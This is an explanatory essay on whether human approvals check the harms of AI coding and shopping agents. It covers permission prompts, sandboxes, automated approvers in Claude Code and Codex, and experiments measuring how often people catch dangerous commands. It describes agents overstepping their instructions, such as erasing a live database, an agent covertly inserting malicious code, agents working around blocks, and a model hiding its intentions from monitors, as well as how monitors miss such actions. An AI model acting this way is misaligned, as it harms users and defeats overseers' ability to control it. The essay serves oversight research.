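# When human deployment decisions stop being a meaningful check on AI harms

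## What does it mean for a human decision to check AI harm?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Some laws now require it, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems. That requirement partly prompted *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which examines what such oversight would have to involve. Much of the confidence in human oversight rests on the assumption that AI is a tool that does nothing until somebody uses it, so a person always decides whether the harm happens.

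The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng stated the assumption clearly in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025). He compared AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, and wrote of AI: "How someone chooses to use it determines whether it is harmful or beneficial." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly argued in July 2026 for treating AI agents as tools, not humanlike beings (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings*). In an interview that October, he called the technology "completely in our control" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*).

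Ng grants that some things are unsafe however well people use them, such as an airplane that has a large chance of mishap even with an attentive and skilled pilot. He groups AI with laptops instead because it is a general-purpose technology. That grouping fits less well for a system that works alone for hours, since the decision to start it determines much less of what happens afterward. Huang thinks stronger containment and monitoring would have prevented every incident so far. He compares AI to the early web, when one click on the wrong page could give a home computer a virus. Browser makers solved that problem by isolating websites from the rest of the computer.

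### Two readings of the assumption

The assumption could mean only that some human choice is among the causes of every AI harm. A stronger reading is that someone who could foresee and prevent the harm decided to let it go ahead.

The weak reading is close to a truism, because people build every AI system and people switch it on. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) counts an actor as causally responsible for an event if the actor was *a* cause of it, which only requires being a necessary element in some set of conditions sufficient for the event. The engineer who trained the model passes that test, and the electrician who wired the data centre probably does too. Under the paper's account, moral responsibility requires causal responsibility, and also that the person could practically have chosen not to cause the event and could reasonably have foreseen the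 consequences.

A human decision is a check only on the strong reading, where the person deciding might have stopped the harmful thing because it was harmful. The two readings are easy to confuse, but the fact that somebody chose to deploy a system doesn't show that anybody could have stopped what it did. In Huang's example, everyone who caught a virus from a website had chosen to click, but an infected page often looked like any other, so choosing whether to click gave them no way to refuse the virus in particular. The remedy changed what a page could reach and let people keep clicking as before.

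A third version of the tool view concerns the nature of AI. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) objects to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself, which machines currently cannot do. In Margaryan's view, AI is a tool that "should remain firmly under human control". This describes an aim, so one can accept all of it and still not know how much control people have now, or whether anyone looked at a given action before it took effect.

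People disagree about whether a decision made long before a harm can serve as a check on it. Defenders of the "AI as normal technology" position, who regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, are more confident that it can.

### Agents, prompts and pull requests

In software, the word "agent" implies less than it does in Margaryan's usage. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools to run commands, edit files or open web pages. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and instructs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so a subagent's user is typically another agent. A log entry that reads "approved by user" therefore might not refer to a person. A delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which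 authority for an action passes.

Permission prompts and sandboxes both limit what an agent does. With a permission prompt, the agent asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file, and waits for the answer. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which the agent may act without asking. It might, for example, let the agent edit anything in one folder but block all access to the internet. Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's agency, which depends on what its tools allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far its designers let it run without the user. In those terms, a sandbox mostly limits agency and a permission prompt limits autonomy. An agent can have very little of one and a lot of the other. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching.

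Programmers also have a checkpoint that is older than AI agents. Anyone who wants to change a team's shared codebase opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review (Meta calls it a diff). Merging the pull request adds the change to the codebase, and the change can then go to customers. Some teams use auto-merge, which adds the change once it meets automated conditions, without a person deciding on that change.

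### Where a person may decide

In an invented but ordinary case, a small online shop's checkout page charges sales tax twice when a customer pays with a gift voucher. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. To test the fix on clean data, the agent runs a command that erases old orders, but the command reaches the shop's live database instead of the test copy. A person may have made a decision at any of eight points.

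1. Building the model. Staff at an AI company choose the training data and methods. They have never heard of the shop.
2. Releasing the model. Managers at the company decide whether outsiders may use it, going by tests of its general behaviour.
3. Adopting it. The shop's head of engineering decides that the team will use the agent.
4. Setting permissions. Someone at the shop decides which files, databases and websites the agent may reach, and which commands require a prompt. Here that person gave the agent a password that also opens the live database.
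5. Giving the task. The developer types a request to fix the double tax, which is harmless.
6. Approving the plan. The agent lists its intended steps, one of which is "reset test data". That sounds harmless too.
7. Approving an action. A permission prompt shows the exact command, including the address of the live database.
8. Merging the code. A colleague reads the pull request. The fix is correct, and the orders have been gone for an hour.

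The third and fourth points make up the deployment decision, which is a person's or organisation's choice to use an AI system for a particular purpose, with given permissions. The last three are approvals, in which a person explicitly consents to a particular plan, action or code change before it takes effect. In automated decisions about people, the equivalent approval is consent to the decision in a single case. The harm is clearly visible only at the seventh point. Someone at the fourth might have foreseen the general kind of harm that happens when an agent has that password.

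How people set up the agent determines whether the sixth and seventh points exist. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a deliberate design decision, separate from capability, so developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action or let it run freely. They describe five roles for the user, from operator, who drives the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan directly, while a consultant can only ask the agent to change it. If the shop's developer had switched off the prompts, or handed them to an automated approver (a model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person), that would also have been a human choice. The weak reading would still hold, but there would have been no point at which a person could have seen the harm coming.

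### What makes a decision point a meaningful check

Having a person at a decision point may not prevent harm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, distinguishes meaningful oversight, which improves the decisions, from a formality or symbolic gesture. The literature offers several lists of what oversight needs. For approving what an AI system does, these can be summarized as roughly five conditions: information, competence, time, authority to refuse, and an effect on the outcome.

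Information means the person can see what makes the proposal harmful. Gaube and colleagues split this into three steps, any of which can fail: the cue must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the shop, the prompt must show the database address, and the developer must read that far and recognise the address as the live one. Adding an explanation does not always help. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. When the machine's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

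Better AI makes competence the hardest condition for a human overseer to meet. In a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. A developer who could not have written the agent's code may also be unable to judge it.

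The time a decision needs depends on what is being decided. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows a person driving with judging whether it shows an offence. Volume also matters, because people become less attentive as they answer many requests for approval (approval fatigue).

People can lack the authority to refuse either formally or in practice. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS describes operators who have the power to override a system but are afraid to use it in case the system turns out to be right.

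The last condition is that a refusal changes what happens. It has to come before the harm, and the agent must not be able to reach the same result by another route. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn of an "illusion of human control" where an organisation gives people responsibility but no means to prevent harm. Approval in such a setting is nominal, because the person recording it would have given it whether or not the proposal was harmful.

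These five conditions leave a gap because they omit the overseer's motives. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that a person oversees effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (knowledge of the system and of what intervening would do), self-control and fitting intentions. The first two overlap with the five conditions, while the other two concern the overseer's own state. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of an overseer acting under someone's threat, who lacks self-control. An overseer who does not care about the job lacks fitting intentions. The EDPS reports field experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

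### Measuring a check

Looking at what an overseer refuses is simpler than checking the conditions one at a time, which is slow and leaves each condition open to dispute. It also tests motive, because an overseer who does not care will not refuse the right things.

Let *c*, the catch rate, be the chance that a person refuses a harmful proposal, and let *f* be the chance that the person refuses a harmless one. A decision point is a meaningful check when *c* is much higher than *f* and the refusals come in time to prevent the harm.

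Suppose a share *p* of all proposals is harmful. The harmful share among the *approved* proposals is then

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

If *c* equals *f*, the factors for refusal cancel and the expression reduces to *p*. Approved proposals are then as dangerous as unreviewed ones, so approval is no evidence of safety.

The approach comes from signal detection theory, a body of work on how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same set-up for an overseer who accepts or rejects an AI recommendation: rejecting a flawed one is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. The theory's standard measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a probability into a position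 on the bell curve. It is zero when *c* equals *f*, and at zero, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) puts it, the detector cannot distinguish signal from noise. (Signal detection papers often use the letter *c* for something else, the observer's general readiness to say yes or no.)

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of which are harmful, and three reviewers each go through all of them.

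| Reviewer | *c* | *f* | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | Harmful share of approved | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each proposal | 0.75 | 0.05 | 5 | 931 | 0.5% | 2.3 |
| Refuses one in twenty at random | 0.05 | 0.05 | 19 | 931 | 2.0% | 0 |
| Refuses nearly everything | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 98 | 1.0% | 0.4 |

The reviewer who reads each proposal approves 93.6% of them, and the one who refuses at random approves 95%. A manager who looked only at approval rates could hardly tell the two apart, although the random reviewer lets through almost four times as many harmful proposals. Random refusal does block one of the twenty harmful proposals, but the shop would get the same benefit from using the agent 5% less. The reviewer who refuses nearly everything catches the most harmful proposals of the three, but also blocks 882 pieces of good work, which few employers would tolerate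 for long.

So a rise in *c* alone is not evidence of a better check. *Beyond Accuracy* hypothesizes that longer records of an AI system's working make overseers more willing to reject, which raises false alarms on correct work without necessarily changing how well they tell good work from bad.

Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which proposals were harmful. Ordinary approval logs seldom record this, so experimenters plant errors and count how many of them people catch. The catch rate also treats all harms alike unless someone counts the severe ones separately. For example, a reviewer who stops nineteen typing errors but approves the deletion of a database has a catch rate of 95%.

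The two numbers also depend on what counts as a proposal. When the shop's head of engineering adopted the agent, that decision approved every command the agent would ever run, so *c* and *f* were both zero for single commands. The same decision may have been a good check on whole products, if the head of engineering had turned down two worse agents the month before. Setting permissions falls between the two. Without anyone reading individual commands, a rule that keeps the agent out of the live database would have blocked the erasure and let nearly all the harmless commands through, making *c* well above *f* for that kind of accident.

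## Which actions of an AI agent still wait for a person?

In the shop example, the developer's only chance to foresee the harm was at the permission prompt. By the end of 2026, few of a coding agent's actions triggered a prompt. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now stops to ask its user mainly when a model has refused several actions, when a command would delete something like the user's home folder, or when the user has set a rule that requires a prompt. Personal agents that shop and send email still stop to ask before each purchase.

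### How an action gets through

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In either product, an action can go ahead because it stays within a permitted area, a standing rule allows it, an automated approver approves it, or the user agrees to it. The two products apply these tests in different orders.

As of May 2026, the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* place Codex in a sandbox, where it can read files, make edits and run commands inside the project folder, with no network access. Anything within those limits runs immediately, without review. The agent needs approval to edit a file elsewhere or to reach a website. Users can exempt some commands in advance with a standing rule that names their opening words, so a rule for `cargo test` lets the agent run a project's tests without asking. Other requests go to the user.

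If the user has switched on a feature called Auto-review, a second agent answers most of those requests instead, while the sandbox's limits stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this agent reads the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands and their results, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, approves high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them, and refuses critical ones.

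Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode, and there the standing rules come first. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, which documents the settings of late November 2026, sets out a fixed order in which the first matching step decides:

1. The user's own rules allow, refuse or force a prompt for particular commands.
2. Claude Code allows actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder.
3. A second model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else, which is mostly shell commands and network access.

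There are exceptions at each step. For example, the classifier reviews changes to the agent's own configuration files even if a rule allows them. Auto mode also suspends rules broad enough to let any code run. Suppose the shop's developer had once allowed every command beginning with `python`. With auto mode off, that rule would have let a Python script erase the orders without a prompt. In auto mode, the script would have gone to the classifier.

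By default the classifier blocks a long list of actions, including production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, and merging a pull request that no person has approved. Users can add limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to push code until they have looked at it. The classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action, so unlike a written rule, a limit set in conversation can be lost when the software condenses a long session.

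Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic withholds these so that the agent can't argue its way to approval and hostile instructions on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier can also miss relevant context. If the shop's agent had read the database address in a settings file, the classifier would see the address in the command but not the line in the file that labelled it as live.

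The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, then takes a slower look at whatever the first stage flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. They missed 17% of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, though that sample had only 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. In one case, it took "Clean up the PR" (the pull request) as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code, which the user hadn't mentioned.

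### What happens after a block

A refusal usually goes back to the agent, and a person learns of it at the time only if they are watching the screen. Both products give the agent a reason and instruct it to look for a safer way to continue without working around the block. An agent that keeps trying may still find a way around the block that the approver doesn't recognise, so both companies cap the number of refusals. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews.

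In Codex, the user can approve one refused action for one retry, but Auto-review also checks the retry and can refuse it again.

Sometimes there is nobody to ask, because a script started the agent. In Anthropic's original design, Claude Code shut down such a run when it reached the cap. By November 2026, the run continued without the blocked action. When a command would delete a critical folder, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of that kind without asking.

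### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

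A person therefore decided on about one action in 3,300. With manual approval, a person would have had to decide on all 720 requests, or about one action in 14. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that interruptions generally fall by a factor of roughly 200, and note that the ratios depend on the sandbox and the kind of work.

A user can read three requests more carefully than 720. But these three reached the user because the reviewer had refused them and the agent had found no alternative, so the user can correct the reviewer only when it is too strict. If one of the 713 approved actions was harmful, the user never had a chance to refuse it. In tests on synthetic examples of agents overstepping their instructions, Auto-review refused 90.3% and wrongly let the rest through.

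Whoever set the sandbox's limits determined what the 9,280 sandboxed actions could do, but that was a deployment decision, not an approval of the actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check, or could make a dangerous request appear benign. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

### How people answer the prompts they get

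Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); an earlier engineering article from the company gave 93%. Anthropic plausibly takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but careful users would approve about as many if nearly all the prompts were harmless. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, in which 1,053 paid testers did badly, is better evidence.

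Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. Many of these rejections are probably ordinary disagreements about how to do the work, not signs that the user saw a danger, since the button reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change. Still, users who reject this many plans must be reading at least some of them.

When Claude Code presents a plan, the first choice it normally offers is to approve the plan and continue in auto mode. The plan can then be the last thing a person approves, even when it doesn't show the harm, as in the shop.

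Many users have set up their agents to show few or no permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips almost all of them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules cover an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as permissive as allowing any command, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. The share of users with such standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

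Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts.

Because of these rules, the 97% figure covers only the prompts that remain after users have removed the ones that annoyed them most. It excludes every action that a rule approved months earlier.

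### Do experienced users supervise less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the company's API to study how much freedom people give its agents. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* recounts the study's finding that users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%.

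The same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users, according to a summary of the study at jc-aiwiki. A turn is the agent's work in response to one message. The typical turn lasted 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The first trend gives some reason to worry about lost oversight. A user who approves everything in advance can no longer refuse an action before it happens, and an interruption may come too late. The command that erased the shop's orders could have finished before anyone could stop it. Someone also has to be watching to interrupt. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks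 in when he needs to. He had recently started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m.

The second trend supports a more favorable interpretation, in which people move from approving actions in advance to monitoring them as they learn where the agent goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual. Someone who lets routine commands run and stops an unusual one may well be a better check than someone who approves every command.

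The percentages fit both accounts. Interruptions would rise somewhat anyway when users stop approving each action, because they can no longer object at the prompt. The rates also don't distinguish stopping a dangerous command from stopping a slow or mistaken one. Monitoring is a convincing substitute for approval where people can undo the work, as with edits to code that keeps a full history, but a poor one for deletions, payments and messages.

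### The defaults changed in 2026

Those users were overriding Claude Code's default when they switched off their prompts, but within months that default had changed. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* gave developers instructions for turning it on. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April, also as an option, and in May Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default.

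Anthropic went further on 14 August, when it began starting new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. The company argued that prompts required developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same subscriptions the following week. By late November, current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan when a person opened a session in a terminal or the code editor VS Code.

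Some sessions still start in manual mode, including those at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Runs that a script starts without choosing a mode also start in manual mode. In these runs, manual mode alone doesn't involve a person, because Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up a rule or program to grant it.

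According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't produce safe behaviour, but would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

The February study's findings can't be assumed to apply to new users in December, who get few prompts from the first day without having chosen that. Experienced users who turned off prompts in January had made a choice, perhaps after hundreds of sessions. But their auto-approved actions often had no reviewer of any kind, while a classifier reviews the riskier actions of the December users.

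Some developers still approve an agent's actions manually when an error would reach other people or be hard to reverse. The Nuro engineer switches out of auto mode when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, so that he can check each review before it goes out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every action by hand when a session can alter production infrastructure.

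### Agents that shop and send email

Makers of consumer agents have so far set a similar limit on actions involving money. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that when the user isn't working with a Dot, it looks for useful things to do through read-only access to the user's connected apps. In one example from OpenAI's launch, a Dot found that its user had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. Users also define what their Dots may do on their own, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts.

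The user must approve every purchase made through OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet by reviewing the items and the total, picking a card, and confirming with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) described this process in November. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that the approval requirement remained when OpenAI opened Wallet to cheaper US subscriptions on 2 December.

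Meta's Muse, another personal agent, can compare products after the user has closed the app. It needs a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). It also asks the user before sending an email, according to Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (2026). Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that every interaction with the outside world passes through Sentinel, an automated component the agent can't override, and that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack.

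A purchase prompt is much easier to review than a shell command. It shows an item and a price, the buyer usually knows whether they want the item, and there are far fewer purchases in a day than commands in a coding session.

Other settings leave more to whoever configures the agent. Workplace agents in ChatGPT ask for human approval by default before they change anything in a connected app, but an agent's author can change that default, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. ChatGPT has no standard account-wide setting that allows all actions in connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, although users may be able to allow all actions for a single app. The purchase prompt may not be permanent, since Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

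## How many harmful actions does a person's approval stop?

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people refused 13.6% of the plainly dangerous commands that a coding agent seemed to propose. In other experiments, the figure ranged from 6% to about two thirds. Much of that variation probably comes from how easily people could see the harm and how much reason they had to expect it.

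### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

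The testers refused the command in 143 sessions. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated approver, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

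If a command ran only when both the person and auto mode approved it, the pair would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the person refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the person would have refused 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16. People mostly caught commands that auto mode also caught, presumably the most obvious ones.

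Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Some of the drop in refusals is probably approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

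### The approval rate and the catch rate

Nearly all prompts are harmless, so the 97% approval rate in ordinary use doesn't measure how many harmful ones people stop. The experiment measured this directly, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users do for all prompts, they were nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one early in a session, and less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. On that assumption, *d′*, which is zero when a reviewer can't tell harmful from harmless, fell from 0.9 to 0.2.

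### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers had nothing to lose, because they were paid to complete sessions in a throwaway environment. Unlike them, a developer whose agent can reach a live database has a reason to read the prompt and knows which database is live. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about software, because the article's text calls them professional testers, while the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduced, calls them developers. All of this suggests that people catch more harmful actions on their own projects.

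Other features of the study made the task easier than real work. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the harmful step in the shop example appeared in the plan as "reset test data". The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. Auto mode's classifier is also meant to detect commands that are flagrantly dangerous and that nobody asked for. The 89% figure is therefore probably a less reliable guide to everyday performance than the low human figure, which has some independent support.

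### What other experiments found

People did worse in the closest independent study, *Coding With "Enemy"*. Over 100 participants each spent about five hours on a coding task with one of four frontier models, while the agent tried to insert malicious code. Of these developers, 94% failed to detect the sabotage. The study attributes this to minimal code review, plausible cover stories and too much trust in the agent. In one condition, warnings from a safety monitor made sabotage succeed less often, but 56% of participants still accepted the malicious code.

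That last figure matters wherever a person can overrule an automated approver. If Anthropic's testers had been given the final say over auto mode and had answered as they did, they would have overturned 800 of its 937 blocks. A warning would presumably have made many of them look more carefully, but the sabotage study suggests that it wouldn't have been enough for everyone.

People do better on smaller tasks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the visible checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Their catch rate rose from 28%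 in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions did. The defects were in finished code, which people can study at leisure, so the figures don't transfer directly to permission prompts.

The best evidence that approval can work comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people with no software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. The 34 participants who reviewed actions one at a time refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and only about 6% of the actions that the task required. They distinguished the two kinds of action with a *d′* of about 1.8, so their approval was a meaningful check.

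Most people (79%) refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. They seem to have judged each action by whether they would mind it, which is reasonable, so some of the actions Yan counted as "misses" were probably not harms.

In a second group, a model handled routine actions and passed ten of the 18 to the person, including all seven overreaching ones. People refused 53.9% of the overreaching actions. Seeing eight fewer prompts didn't improve their judgment, although 18 prompts in a day are too few to tire anyone much. A third group set standing rules beforehand, mostly chose to be asked each time, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so people's sense of control is a poor guide to how much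 overreach they stop.

Players of a browser game did better still. They approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure and missed about one threat in three over some 409,000 decisions, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. This was not a controlled experiment, and people who choose to play such a game probably know something about security. But they read shell commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and caught perhaps five times the share of dangerous ones. The obvious difference is that the players knew they were looking for threats. Yan's participants weren't told to look for overreach, but it appeared in seven of the 18 actions they saw, which were described in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones, which is much closer to a developer's ordinary day.

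Supervising a web agent also helps somewhat. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that human supervision helped an agent avoid manipulative page designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, though the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental load increased. Clearer displays may help less than hoped. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

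### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it took flagged Claude Code sessions from its safety pipeline, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database.

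At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 involved serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Such a difference in flagging is plausible because auto mode sessions run longer and so give the pipeline more to flag.

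Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was still optional at the time. Some developers go back to manual approval when an agent can touch production systems, which is when production-level harm is most likely. But longer sessions give an agent more chances to do damage, which should have counted against auto mode. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode didn't make things worse for the people who chose it, but it can't show that manual approval doubles the risk.

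### What automated approvers miss

An automated approver doesn't tire, but how well it does varies enormously with the test:

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: commands planted in testers' sessions | 11% | not reported |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | as above |
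| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic overreach in Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The 17% is the most realistic of these figures but also the least certain. With 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the cases partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. Because a person had already caught some of them, the sample can't be used to estimate how many a person would miss.

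The figure also depends on how many false alarms Anthropic chose to accept. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier's quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage greatly reduced false alarms but let more real cases through. Anthropic, like any reviewer, could catch more real cases by accepting more false alarms.

These measurements date from the first version of auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic says auto mode greatly improves on running an agent with no checks but is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It doesn't recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

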